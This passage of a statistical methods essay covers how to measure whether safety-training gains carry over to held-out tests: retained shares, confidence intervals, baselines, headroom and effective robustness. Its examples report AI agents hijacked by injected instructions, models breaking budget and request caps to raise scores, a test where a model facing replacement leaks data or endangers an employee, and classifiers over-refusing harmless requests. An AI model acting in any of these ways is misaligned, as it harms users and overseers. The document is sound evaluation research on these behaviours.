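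ReDiR does much less against a different kind of attack. The AgentDojo benchmark hides malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads while doing a legitimate task. On Qwen, ReDiR lowered the attack success rate from 20.7% to 13.1%, a retained share of 10% relative to its file-system gain. The share couldn't have exceeded 28% because the baseline was so low, but ReDiR still removed only 7.6 of the 20.7 points. MAGE lowered the rate to 1.2%, but it also cut the agent's success on the legitimate tasks from 83.5% to 69.1%, while ReDiR raised it to 88.7%.

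### Where the ratio breaks down

ToolShield's results on Qwen show how widely the ratio can vary when the in-distribution gain is small. Its file-system gain was 9.0 points, and dividing its gain in each unseen domain by that number gives shares from −111% to 190%. One of the two domains at −111% is the code-hosting site GitLab, where successful attacks rose from 17 to 19 out of 20.

The denominator is even smaller in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, in which Shen (2026) trained a model to do useful work within stated limits. Validation tasks required repairing software and publishing honest test evidence. The original model broke a rule in 1 of 48 Validation attempts, and a model with safety training on Validation broke none. On Allocation, a held-out kind of task about spending within a budget, the original model broke rules in 29 of 48 attempts and the safety-trained model in 27. The retained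 share is 2/1 = 200%. It would have been 100% if the original model had broken a rule in one more Validation attempt, and undefined if it had broken none.

A retained share can exceed 100% because the baseline fails much more often under the shift, leaving more failures to remove. In the multilingual results of Zhang and colleagues, for example, the gain was 8.2 points in Chinese and 61.6 points in Swahili, a retained share of 751%. Excessive refusal can also raise the share. MAGE wrongly refused none of 20 harmless file-system tasks, but 3 of 10 harmless database tasks and 2 of 10 harmless terminal tasks, so some of its 115% on Qwen may come from refusing too much in unfamiliar domains.

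The sign of the retained share can also mislead. If training raised the failure rate by 10 points on both tests, the retained share would be 100%, because dividing one negative gain by another gives a positive number. A negative share could mean that training helped in distribution and did harm under the shift, or the reverse.

A method can also get a high retained share by improving safety only slightly in distribution. Suppose a developer weakened method A so that it failed on 28% of in-distribution cases instead of 4%, with no change in its held-out failure rate of 8%. The in-distribution and held-out gains would both be 12 points, so the retained share would rise from 33% to 100%, even though the model would be less safe in distribution and no safer on held-out cases.

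### How uncertain is a retained share?

Each of the four failure rates comes from a limited number of test cases, and division can magnify their errors. Let G_in and G_out be the two safety gains, and s_in and s_out their standard errors. If the two tests use different prompts, the standard error of the retained share is approximately

√(s_out² + share² × s_in²) / G_in.

If each test has 200 prompts and the results before and after training are treated as separate samples, Method B's gains have standard errors of 4.3 points in distribution and 3.5 points held out. Its share of 42% then has a standard error of about 17 points. The standard error of Method A's share is about 10 points, mainly because A's in-distribution gain is larger. If both of B's gains were a quarter as large with the same standard errors, its share would still be 42%, but the standard error of that share would be 66 points.

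The formula is an approximation, and it is least accurate when the denominator might be zero. Fieller's method avoids this problem by not dividing. For a candidate share r, it computes G_out − r × G_in, which should be near zero if r is the true share. The standard error of this difference is √(s_out² + r² × s_in²), and the 95% interval contains every r for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The interval is 14% to 55% for method A and 12% to 83% for method B, so 200 prompts per test are far too few to tell which method has the higher share.

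The same calculation for the Qwen agent gives an interval of 60% to 88% for ReDiR's share and 70% to 247% for MAGE's. For ToolShield, it excludes only the values between −78% and −12%. The calculation divides by ToolShield's file-system gain, which is 9.0 points with a standard error of 7.6. The true gain could therefore be zero, so the share could take almost any value. These intervals ignore that the agent faced the same tasks with and without each defense. Using task-by-task results would probably narrow them.

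A paired bootstrap can give an interval for the retained share when each prompt has results from before and after training. The evaluator randomly draws from the in-distribution prompts, with repeats allowed, and keeps each prompt's two results together. The evaluator does the same for the held-out prompts, recomputes the retained share, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the shares form the interval. If the in-distribution gain is close to zero or negative in many of the draws, the shares will jump between huge positive and negative values, and it is better to use Fieller's method or report the two gains separately.

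Shen used a paired bootstrap on Allocation to compare the safety-trained model with one trained only to maximize its task score. The score-trained model broke rules in 36 of 48 attempts and the safety-trained model in 27, a difference of 18.8 points with an interval from 2.1 to 35.4. On Validation, the score-trained model broke rules in all 48 attempts and the safety-trained model in none, an in-distribution gain of 100 points. The retained share is therefore 19%, with an interval of about 2% to 35%.

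That interval accounts for the choice of tasks but not for variation between training runs. Alderete and colleagues trained each version of their classifier 9 or 15 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. They measured how often the classifiers flagged held-out prompts that look harmful but are harmless. The standard deviation of this over-refusal rate across runs was between 8.8 and 19.6 points, depending on the version, compared with between 0.4 and 2.0 points for balanced accuracy on familiar prompts.

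The over-refusal test had 15,000 prompts, so the sampling error for any one model was at most 0.4 points. A bootstrap over prompts would give a very narrow interval, but the rate from another training run could easily be 20 points outside it. Because training runs varied this much, Alderete and colleagues could establish that writing reasons reduced over-refusal in one version, where the rate fell by 36.9 points, but not in another, where it fell by 11.5.

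Other held-out results varied less. On a set of synthetic jailbreaks, the standard deviation of balanced accuracy was between 1.5 and 3.7 points. With training, the best classifier on that set improved from 50.6% to 69.6% there and from 51.5% to 84.6% on familiar prompts. Its retained share is therefore 57%, with a standard deviation of about 9 points across runs. With several runs, it is safer to average the gains before dividing, because one run with a tiny in-distribution gain can dominate an average of ratios.

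### Zero failures in 48 attempts

In another of Shen's experiments, the model had to complete jobs without exceeding a cap on outside requests. After safety training, it made no "certified profitable" violations in 48 attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of a violation, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^48. This is 5% when p is about 6%, so the result rules out violation rates above about 6% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 3%, because a model with that rate would still have no violations in 48 attempts 23% of the time. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 300 attempts without a violation.

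The 48 attempts weren't independent, though, because the model tried each of 24 tasks twice. If both attempts at a task always ended the same way, there would be only 24 independent observations, and the upper limit would be about 12%.

The zero also depends on a narrow definition. A violation is certified as profitable only if the model breaks a rule and scores higher than any rule-abiding strategy could. In 4 of the same 48 attempts, the model broke the cap but did not score that high. Tests on 24 new tasks, with different caps and wordings, found 1 certified violation in 288 attempts. When each account had its own cap, there were 3 in 96. These results are consistent with a low but nonzero rate.

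This matters more for a retained share when the baseline is low. The original model made certified violations in 12.5% of attempts. If the true rate after training were 6% rather than 0%, the in-distribution gain would be about 6.5 points instead of 12.5, and any share calculated from it would nearly double. With a baseline of 75%, the same error would hardly change the result. A bootstrap won't reveal the problem, because resampling 48 zeros always gives zero.

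### Preserving a fraction of an effect

Medical researchers face a similar question in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. They run such trials when it would be unethical to give some patients a placebo. Let P, C and N be the rates of bad outcomes with a placebo, the current drug and the new drug. The current drug's effect is P − C. If the new drug must preserve at least half of that effect, then P − N must be at least half of P − C, which is the same as

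N − C ≤ 0.5 × (P − C).

The right-hand side is the margin. The trial has no placebo group, so researchers estimate P − C from older trials, often using the cautious end of its confidence interval. They set the margin in advance. The new drug passes if the whole confidence interval for N − C is below the margin.

Safety researchers could borrow the form of this test. To see whether at least half of a gain survives, they can check whether G_out − 0.5 × G_in is clearly above zero, which is Fieller's calculation with r set to 0.5. For ReDiR on Qwen, the difference is 16.5 points with a standard error of 4.2, so it passes. For ToolShield on Qwen, the difference is 2.6 points with a standard error of 5.6, so the test was too small to show whether ToolShield kept at least half of its gain.

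It is also worth fixing the margin in advance, as Alderete and colleagues did when they compared full fine-tuning of a classifier with a method that updates far fewer parameters. They decided to call the two equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference in accuracy fell within 2 points of zero. Full fine-tuning came out 2.06 points ahead, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.95, so the test was inconclusive. Someone choosing the margin after seeing this result could have picked 3 points and reported that the methods were equivalent, or picked 1 point and reported that they were not.

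The comparison with drug trials does not hold for the placebo rate, because P is the same on both sides of a trial's inequality, while b_in and b_out can be far apart in a retained share. As a result, even a method that blocks every attack can fail the test of preserving half. ReDiR on Ministral let no attacks through, but its difference is only 1.7 points with a standard error of 3.8, so it does not pass.

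The safety version of the performance gap recovered matches the drug trial more closely. The untrained baseline corresponds to the placebo, the copy trained with the held-out condition to the current drug, and the model trained without it to the new drug. All three are measured on the held-out test. Developers can measure the baseline directly because testing an untrained model harms no patients, whereas drug trials have to assume that the current drug still works as well as it did in older studies.

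## Which baseline should the trained model be compared with?

A held-out failure rate shows what safety training achieved only when it is compared with a baseline. The calculations so far have used the same model before safety training as the baseline, but at least three others are possible, and each suits a different question.

| Baseline | What it is | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | The same model without the safety training under study | What did the training change in total? |
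| Control | The same model after an equal amount of training on other data | What did the content of the safety data contribute? |
| Zero-shot model | The pretrained model, with no examples of the task | How much could the model do already? |
| Rival method | The same starting model, trained another way for the same purpose | Which method should a developer use? |

### What each baseline isolates

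Comparing the trained model with the untrained one measures the total effect of training, including effects that have nothing to do with safety. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had language models assign crews to trading voyages and give their answers in a set format. Before seeing any examples of the task, one version of GLM-4.5-Air chose the crew that the rules required in 16% of cases and gave an answer that the scoring program couldn't read in 57%. After fine-tuning on examples, it chose the right crew in 98% of cases. Some of that 82-point gain must come from learning the format.

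On a test of harmful behavior, the untrained model can instead look safe because it lacks skill, as may have happened with Olmo in Welsh and Georgian. The training then looks less effective than it was.

A control removes effects like these by giving the comparison model the same amount of training on different data. The choice of data matters, as an experiment in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns from more documents, and alignment midtraining uses documents about how AI systems should behave. One model was trained on about 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, another was trained on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then had the same training in reasoning.

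On seven tests of chat behavior, the model midtrained on text about good AI systems did at least as well as the model that skipped midtraining, and much better on some. The model midtrained on text about bad AI systems also did at least as well as the one that skipped midtraining. The two midtrained models differed clearly on only two tests, and each did better on one, so the good example set by the fictional AI systems probably wasn't what helped. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the models. Testing that would require a fourth model, midtrained on the same amount of unrelated text, because the model that skipped midtraining also had less training.

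A rival method is a harder baseline to beat, but only if its developers had a fair chance to make it work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and flattery. For comparison, they collected ideas for seven of the ten from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

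But the agents had large advantages. They could revise their methods after seeing the scores, which the humans couldn't do. Their winning method was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated its score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, so any improvement was enough for the agents to win.

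### Elicitation and the headroom share

The zero-shot baseline is useful when a model already has most of the ability that a test requires. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, based their metrics on it. They studied reward models, which pick the better of two responses to an instruction and which developers use to train other models. They fine-tuned a reward model on one kind of instruction, called the source, and tested it on another, called the target. For example, they trained one on Python programming and tested it on questions about US history.

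Their metrics use three accuracies, all on the target test:

- S is the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on the source.
- Z is the zero-shot accuracy. The zero-shot model always picks the response that the pretrained model finds more predictable.
- T is the accuracy after fine-tuning on the target itself, using the best available method.

T is an estimate of what the model is capable of. A model might do badly on Spanish instructions because its pretraining included little Spanish, and it would be wrong to blame the fine-tuning for that. Clymer and colleagues therefore wanted to know what share of the examples within the model's ability it actually gets right. If every example that it gets right is within its ability, that share is the number right divided by the number within its ability:

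elicitation = S / T.

The zero-shot model has an elicitation of its own, Z / T. Subtracting it leaves the part that fine-tuning added:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T.

A third metric uses the same three numbers but divides by the improvement that was available:

headroom share = (S − Z) / (T − Z).

This measure has the same form as the performance gap recovered, with the zero-shot model in place of the weak supervisor. It also equals differential elicitation divided by its maximum, (T − Z) / T, which a method reaches when it matches training on the target. That maximum is well below 100% unless the zero-shot model gets almost everything wrong.

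Suppose Z is 60% and T is 90%. The table shows the three metrics for a method that reaches 75% and for three reference cases.

| Result of fine-tuning on the source | S | Elicitation | Differential elicitation | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial transfer | 75% | 83% | 17% | 50% |
| No effect | 60% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Random guessing between two responses | 50% | 56% | −11% | −33% |
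| As good as training on the target | 90% | 100% | 33% | 100% |

A method that does nothing should score zero, but its elicitation score is 67%. Differential elicitation and headroom share, which both subtract Z, correctly give it zero. None of the three metrics gives zero to random guessing, and the two that subtract Z can make guessing look helpful. If Z were 40% instead of 60%, a coin toss would have a differential elicitation of +11% and a headroom share of +20%.

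This can happen in practice. Clymer and colleagues designed some of their tests to catch models that prefer natural-sounding text to obedient text. In one, the instruction mentions a $100 reward for disobeying it. On tests of this type, random guessing had an average differential elicitation of +8%, and LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, had +9%. On tests that only changed the topic, difficulty or format, random guessing had −24% and LoRA had +7%. LoRA's two scores are almost the same, but it beat random guessing by only 1 percentage point on the first type of test and by 31 points on the second.

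High elicitation can be equally misleading. The model trained on Python programming got 84% of the US history questions right, an elicitation of 87%. T was therefore about 97%, and a coin toss would have had an elicitation of about 52%. Clymer and colleagues warn that strong results like this may come from a strong zero-shot model. Across their 69 source-target pairs, the fine-tuned model's accuracy correlated with zero-shot accuracy (r = 0.7). The fine-tuned model agreed with the zero-shot model on 70% of examples, but picked the response that followed the instruction on only 66%.

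On the 15 hardest pairs, the best method had an average differential elicitation of 12%, out of a possible 48%. Since that maximum is 1 − Z/T, a method with no effect would have an average elicitation of 52%, and the best method had 64%. A report could accurately say that this method elicited 64% of the model's ability, added 12 percentage points, or achieved about 25% of the possible improvement (its headroom share).

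For a single test and a single starting model, Z and T are the same for every method, so all three metrics rank the methods in the same order, by S. The metrics can disagree across tests or models. On a second test with Z at 85%, S at 89% and T at 90%, elicitation would be 99%, differential elicitation 4% and the headroom share 80%. Differential elicitation would then show better transfer to the first test, while the other two metrics would show better transfer to the second.

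Another practical advantage of the headroom share for safety work is that it is the same whether the score counts successes or failures. In the first example, the failure rates are 40% for the zero-shot model, 25% after training on the source and 10% after training on the target. The headroom share is (40 − 25) / (40 − 10), again 50%. Elicitation calculated from the same failure rates is 25/10, or 250%, which is meaningless. Anyone who uses elicitation or differential elicitation needs to convert failure rates to success rates first.

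### Choosing the ceiling

Both T and the headroom share depend on what counts as the best attainable score. Training on the target is a sensible way to estimate that score, but the estimate can be too high. Fine-tuning may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had, so Clymer and colleagues used at most 650 target examples. The model may also learn a shortcut. In their tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, certain prompts always had the same correct answer. A model trained on those tests could learn to recognize the prompts, so they measured T on a version without those prompts.

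Chen and colleagues use a perfect score as the ceiling instead. Their "safety headroom closed" is (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), which for the example above is 15/40, or 37.5% rather than 50%. In terms of failure rates, it equals the relative reduction, (b_out − t_out) / b_out. It needs no training data from the held-out condition, but a perfect score may be impossible, for instance because some test labels are wrong.

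Like the performance gap recovered, the headroom share becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the ceiling. With Z at 89% and T at 90%, one extra percentage point of accuracy raises the headroom share by 100 points. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues use a test only if the untrained model scores below 90% on it. They also require a score above 5%, because a model that scores almost zero may lack an ability needed for the test, in which case safety training can't be expected to help.

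### Model spec midtraining and its rival

The choice between two reasonable baselines can turn a large gain into a small one. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss a model spec, a text in which a developer sets out how its models should behave and why. They then fine-tuned the models on short conversations that follow the spec. In the held-out test, the model works as a company's email agent and discovers that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or putting an employee in danger.

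The baseline was a version of deliberative alignment, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on spec-following conversations that include written reasoning but skips the midtraining. The table shows the share of test cases in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Untrained baseline | Deliberative alignment | With spec midtraining | Gain over untrained (points) | Gain over rival (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
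| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% | 63 | 43 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% | 47 | 7 |

The method did well on both models compared with the untrained baselines. Its gain over deliberative alignment alone was six times as large on Qwen2.5 as on Qwen3, because deliberative alignment had already removed 40 of Qwen3's 54 points. Deliberative alignment used the same kind of fine-tuning, so the method's 7-point gain over it is the better estimate of what midtraining added on Qwen3. The 47-point gain over the untrained baseline combines the effects of midtraining and fine-tuning. Neither figure controls for the extra training that midtraining involves.

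The 7 points also depend on how much data the comparison model was fine-tuned on. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. On Qwen3, deliberative alignment needed about ten times as many examples to match the midtrained model. With enough examples, its misalignment rate also approached zero, and the test was then too easy to distinguish the two. On this test, midtraining might therefore help a developer with only a few thousand fine-tuning examples a lot but add little for one with plenty of data.

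A gain over a strong rival is also more sensitive to small errors. When Baines and colleagues retested the released Qwen3 models, misalignment rates were 50.9% for the untrained baseline, 14.0% for the rival and 10.7% with midtraining. The gain over the untrained baseline fell by about a seventh, from 47 points to 40.2, while the gain over the rival fell by more than half, from 7 points to 3.3. On Qwen2.5, where the rival was much weaker, the gain over it hardly changed, from 43 points to 44.6.

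Another of their experiments shows why the rival shouldn't be the only baseline. They replaced some of the fine-tuning examples with ones that violate the spec. With 2% bad examples, midtrained Qwen2.5 misbehaved in 31% of cases, compared with 65% for the same fine-tuning without midtraining. With 20% bad examples, the midtrained model still did better than the model without midtraining, but it misbehaved in 67% of cases, the same rate as the untrained baseline. A paper that compared the model only with the rival would report an improvement, although the training as a whole had made the model no safer.

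### Rules that fine-tuning left out

In their main experiment, published in September 2026, Baines and colleagues used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. A charter contains seven rules for choosing a crew, and following it often means passing over the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on documents about the charter, and midtrained controls on the same amount of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned both on the same 8,192 decisions, all of which followed the charter but depended on only five of its rules. The other two rules, which appeared only in the midtraining documents, bar crews that have already done three runs that week and break ties in favor of crews with more recent deferrals.

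| Model | Demonstrated rules: control | Demonstrated rules: midtrained | Left-out rules: control | Left-out rules: midtrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 98% | 98% | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 98% | 26% | 37% |

Midtraining raised adherence to the two left-out rules by 34 points in GLM and 11 points in Gemma. Baines and colleagues consider this weak generalization because the midtrained models had read about both rules at length and still broke them about half the time or more. The GLM control, which had never seen either rule, did about as well as random choice among five crews.

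The retained share doesn't work here. Fine-tuning alone taught the demonstrated rules, so midtraining could add almost nothing on them. For GLM, the in-distribution gain rounds to 0 percentage points, so the retained share is 34/0, which is undefined. For Gemma it is 11/2, or 550%, but rounding alone could put it anywhere from about 330% to 1,200%. Each rate also comes from a single training run, so a 2-point difference between two runs may be due to chance.

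The control is still a reasonable baseline. Midtraining was meant to cover cases that the fine-tuning examples didn't, and the headroom share suits that purpose better. The models reached 98% on rules they had been shown. If that is a realistic ceiling, midtraining achieved (53 − 19) / (98 − 19), or 43%, of the possible improvement in GLM and 15% in Gemma. A copy of each model fine-tuned on all seven rules would give a more reliable ceiling.

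### When two baselines disagree about the sign

In a second setting, Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, with odd rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. They midtrained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on programs that used four of its rules and left out four others. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air followed each group of rules before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples.

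| Rules and model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated rules, no midtraining | 0.0% | 77.1% |
| Demonstrated rules, midtrained | 75.8% | 91.2% |
| Left-out rules, no midtraining | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Left-out rules, midtrained | 74.6% | 49.6% |

After both stages of training, the model followed the left-out rules 49.6% of the time. That is 49.6 points higher than the model with the same fine-tuning but no midtraining, and 25 points lower than the same model before fine-tuning. Midtraining taught the model the left-out rules, and fine-tuning then made it follow them less. Reporting only one of these comparisons would misrepresent how the training generalized.

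With all four results, one can also calculate whether the two stages help each other. The interaction is the effect of midtraining on models that also have the fine-tuning, minus its effect on models that don't:

interaction = [score with both − score with fine-tuning only] − [score with midtraining only − score with neither].

For the left-out rules, the interaction is (49.6 − 0.0) − (74.6 − 0.4), or −24.6 points, so midtraining had a smaller effect on the fine-tuned model than on the one that wasn't fine-tuned. For the demonstrated rules, it is −61.7 points, mainly because either stage alone was enough to teach most of them and no model can score above 100%. A negative interaction therefore doesn't always mean that one stage undid the other.

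Baines and colleagues used the interaction to re-examine a small experiment by Li and colleagues, who had fine-tuned two models on identical statements about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one model had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Each model then applied the value from its documents to new subjects, such as art or economic policy. Each model was a good control for the other because their training differed only in content.

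That comparison still doesn't show that the effect depends on both stages, since midtraining on pro-American documents might make a model more pro-American without any fine-tuning on cheese. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, in three of them the midtrained model was more pro-American without the cheese data than with it. Of the 12 interactions they calculated (two values in each of six models), six were clearly positive, one was borderline, and five couldn't be distinguished from zero. Llama had the largest interaction for American values, at +0.160, but its interaction for affordability was slightly negative, at −0.040.

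### What "reduced by a factor of 0.73" means

About half of the charter documents contained worked examples of the rules. To test whether midtraining depended on these, Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of the two left-out rules with the same amount of general description. They report that the uplift from midtraining was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. This could mean that 73% of GLM's uplift remained or that 73% was lost. The table shows both readings, calculated from the original uplifts of 34 and 11 points.

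| Reading | GLM uplift | GLM adherence | Gemma uplift | Gemma adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 and 0.35 are the parts left | 25 points | 44% | 4 points | 30% |
| 0.73 and 0.35 are the parts lost | 9 points | 28% | 7 points | 33% |

The paper's text doesn't settle which reading is right. Taken literally, reducing something by a factor means multiplying it by that factor, which favors the first reading, that each number is the fraction left. But people often use the phrase for the fraction lost. On either reading, the models learned less from descriptions alone, which is the paper's main point. But Gemma relied more on the worked examples if the numbers are the fractions left, and GLM did if they are the fractions lost.

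The paper gives the rates themselves for a related experiment on the smaller Gemma 3 12B. The model was fine-tuned on examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice, then tested on cases in which they conflicted. The control followed the charter in 22% of cases. Midtraining raised this to 65% with worked examples and 37% without them, so the gain without worked examples was 15 points, or 35% of the 43-point gain with them.

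## Is the model safer on held-out tests than its familiar-test score predicts?

Effective robustness measures how far a model's held-out performance exceeds what its score on a familiar, in-distribution test predicts. Models that do better on a familiar test usually do better on a shifted one too, so a low held-out failure rate may be no lower than the familiar-test score predicts. Effective robustness compares the model with a set of other models, whereas every baseline so far has started from the same model as the one under study.

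The measure comes from research on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 classifiers, most of them trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In their example, one model scores 80% on familiar images and 75% on shifted ones, and another scores 90% and 76%. They would call the first more robust because it lost 5 points and the other lost 14. Ranking models by this raw gap rewards doing badly on familiar images, so they correct for it by working out what a model with a given familiar score usually gets on the shifted test.

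### Fitting the line

The first step is to score many ordinary models on both tests and convert each accuracy x to log odds, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). One then fits a straight line with slope w and intercept b, and converts its predictions back to percentages:

predicted held-out accuracy = expit(w × logit(in-distribution accuracy) + b),

effective robustness = actual held-out accuracy − predicted held-out accuracy,

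where expit(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) reverses the logit. The conversion keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, and it straightens a relationship that would otherwise curve near the ends. For 78 classifiers with ordinary ImageNet training, the fit was almost perfect on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the original test (r² = 1.00), and close on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds (r² = 0.95).

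The method works equally well with failure rates. The log odds of failing are the log odds of succeeding with the sign reversed, so the slope stays the same and b changes sign. Effective robustness is then the predicted failure rate minus the actual one, and a positive value still means the model is safer than predicted.

Suppose a line fitted to other safety-trained models has w = 0.5 and b = −1.2. Method A's in-distribution failure rate of 4% has log odds of −3.18. The line gives 0.5 × (−3.18) − 1.2 = −2.79, which converts to a predicted held-out failure rate of 5.8%. The actual rate is 8%, so method A's effective robustness is −2.2 points.

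| Model | In-distribution failures | Predicted held-out failures | Actual held-out failures | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 40% | 19.7% | 20% | −0.3 |
| Method A | 4% | 5.8% | 8% | −2.2 |
| Method B | 16% | 11.6% | 10% | +1.6 |

### Above the line and still worse

Method B is above the line and method A is below it, although A fails less often on both tests. Taori and colleagues paired effective robustness with relative robustness because effective robustness alone could mislead. Relative robustness is a model's held-out accuracy with an intervention minus its held-out accuracy without it. For safety training, relative robustness equals the held-out safety gain, which is 12 points for A and 10 for B.

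They argue that a useful intervention should score above zero on both effective and relative robustness, because a method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests. Some methods did this, including in a test where the familiar score came from single video frames and the shifted score from whichever nearby frame the model handled worst. Classifiers trained to resist tiny malicious changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. Their average relative robustness, calculated for a common network called ResNet-50, was −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results on the shifted frames. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) applied the same two requirements to classifiers fine-tuned on few images and found that the methods it tested often failed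 to meet them.

The double requirement can still reject the safer method. Method B passes and method A fails, even though A has the larger held-out gain and the lower held-out failure rate. A's negative score is useful to researchers because it suggests that A's training helps less under this shift than its in-distribution success would predict, but it isn't a reason to deploy B.

Effective robustness can fall while a model becomes more accurate. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked pretrained image classifiers as they learned a new task. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness rose, peaked, and vanished by the end of training. Accuracy on both the familiar test and ImageNetV2 kept rising during the decline, so stopping at the peak would have produced a less accurate model.

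### What the line showed in earlier research

Between about 2020 and 2023, researchers used lines predicting held-out accuracy from familiar-test accuracy mainly to challenge claims of robustness. Taori and colleagues found that most methods said to make classifiers robust gave little or no benefit on natural shifts beyond what familiar-test accuracy predicted. The main exceptions were classifiers trained on far more data, but more data didn't always help. One classifier trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the line.

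*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in more than 350 language models. The familiar test was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and the shifted tests were 15 other question sets. Most fine-tuned models followed one trend, including those trained with two methods designed for robustness. Models that worked from a prompt alone, with a few examples or none, scored well above what that trend predicted on the shifted tests. But the best of the models given examples only matched the best fine-tuned model on those tests, and it looked more robust because it scored over 10 points lower on SQuAD.

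Plotting networks' shifted accuracy against their familiar accuracy doesn't always give a straight line. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 image networks and compared the two accuracies on 172 pairs of datasets. Only some pairs produced a clear line. In others, networks with nearly identical familiar scores had very different shifted scores, every network did badly on the shifted test, or there was no pattern. For language tasks, Kumar and Mishra report relationships that are straight, bent or V-shaped.

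The way test examples are selected can also bend the line relating familiar-test scores to held-out scores. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 classifier got wrong. Models less accurate than that classifier on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A set of jailbreaks chosen because they broke one model could bend the line for safety scores in the same way.

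### The choice of familiar test

A model's position relative to the line depends on which familiar test is used to make the prediction. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. The YFCC models seemed more robust when ImageNet was the familiar test, but the ImageNet models seemed more robust when the familiar test was drawn from YFCC. A model scores lower on a familiar test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a lower score on the shifted test, and the model's actual score looks better by comparison.

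Method B's positive score could have the same cause. If the in-distribution test resembles A's training prompts more than B's, B's 16% failure rate is partly due to the prompts being unfamiliar. The line would then predict too many held-out failures for B.

Shi and colleagues propose using one familiar test for each kind of training data. With two tests, the line becomes a plane:

predicted held-out accuracy = expit(w₁ × logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ × logit(accuracy on test 2) + b).

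They tried this on 107 models trained on ImageNet, on LAION (a set of captioned web images), or on a mixture. With ImageNet as the only familiar test, the LAION models averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness and the ImageNet models −5.05. With both familiar tests, each average was within 0.02 points of zero. Predictions also improved, with r² rising from 0.216 to 0.982 on a shifted test of sculptures, paintings and other renditions. This undercut a well-known finding about CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) had measured CLIP's advantage against a line fitted to ImageNet-trained models, and most of that kind of advantage disappears with a second familiar test.

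The repair requires knowing what every model trained on, which rules out most comparisons between companies' safety training, though a developer could still use it to compare its own models. Another approach is to keep one familiar test but score it differently. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) found that ordinary image models and models trained with captions followed two separate lines when the predictor was accuracy, but a single line when the predictor was how far their wrong answers were from the right ones. For safety, the closest equivalent would be to replace the failure rate with a graded harm score.

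### Is there a line for safety?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have fitted a line predicting held-out safety scores from familiar-test scores, whether for refusal, jailbreak resistance or agent behavior. The closest work is *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), by Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues. They had language models try to jailbreak other models, and fitted the log odds of success to the difference in general ability between attacker and target. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than the trend predicted. This resembles effective robustness, but the prediction comes from a general knowledge test, not a familiar safety test. Three of the four were also known for refusing harmless requests, so over-refusal may explain part of their apparent strength.

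Enough models have been tested for refusal to try this comparison. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, and the models' estimated levels on two refusal tests had a correlation of 0.89. That is strong, but the r² is only 0.79, so the typical distance from the line would be about 46% of the overall spread between models, compared with 22% at the r² of 0.95 that Taori and colleagues found for ObjectNet. A new method would therefore need a large effect to stand out. It is also unclear which of the two tests should count as familiar, since developers rarely publish their safety data.

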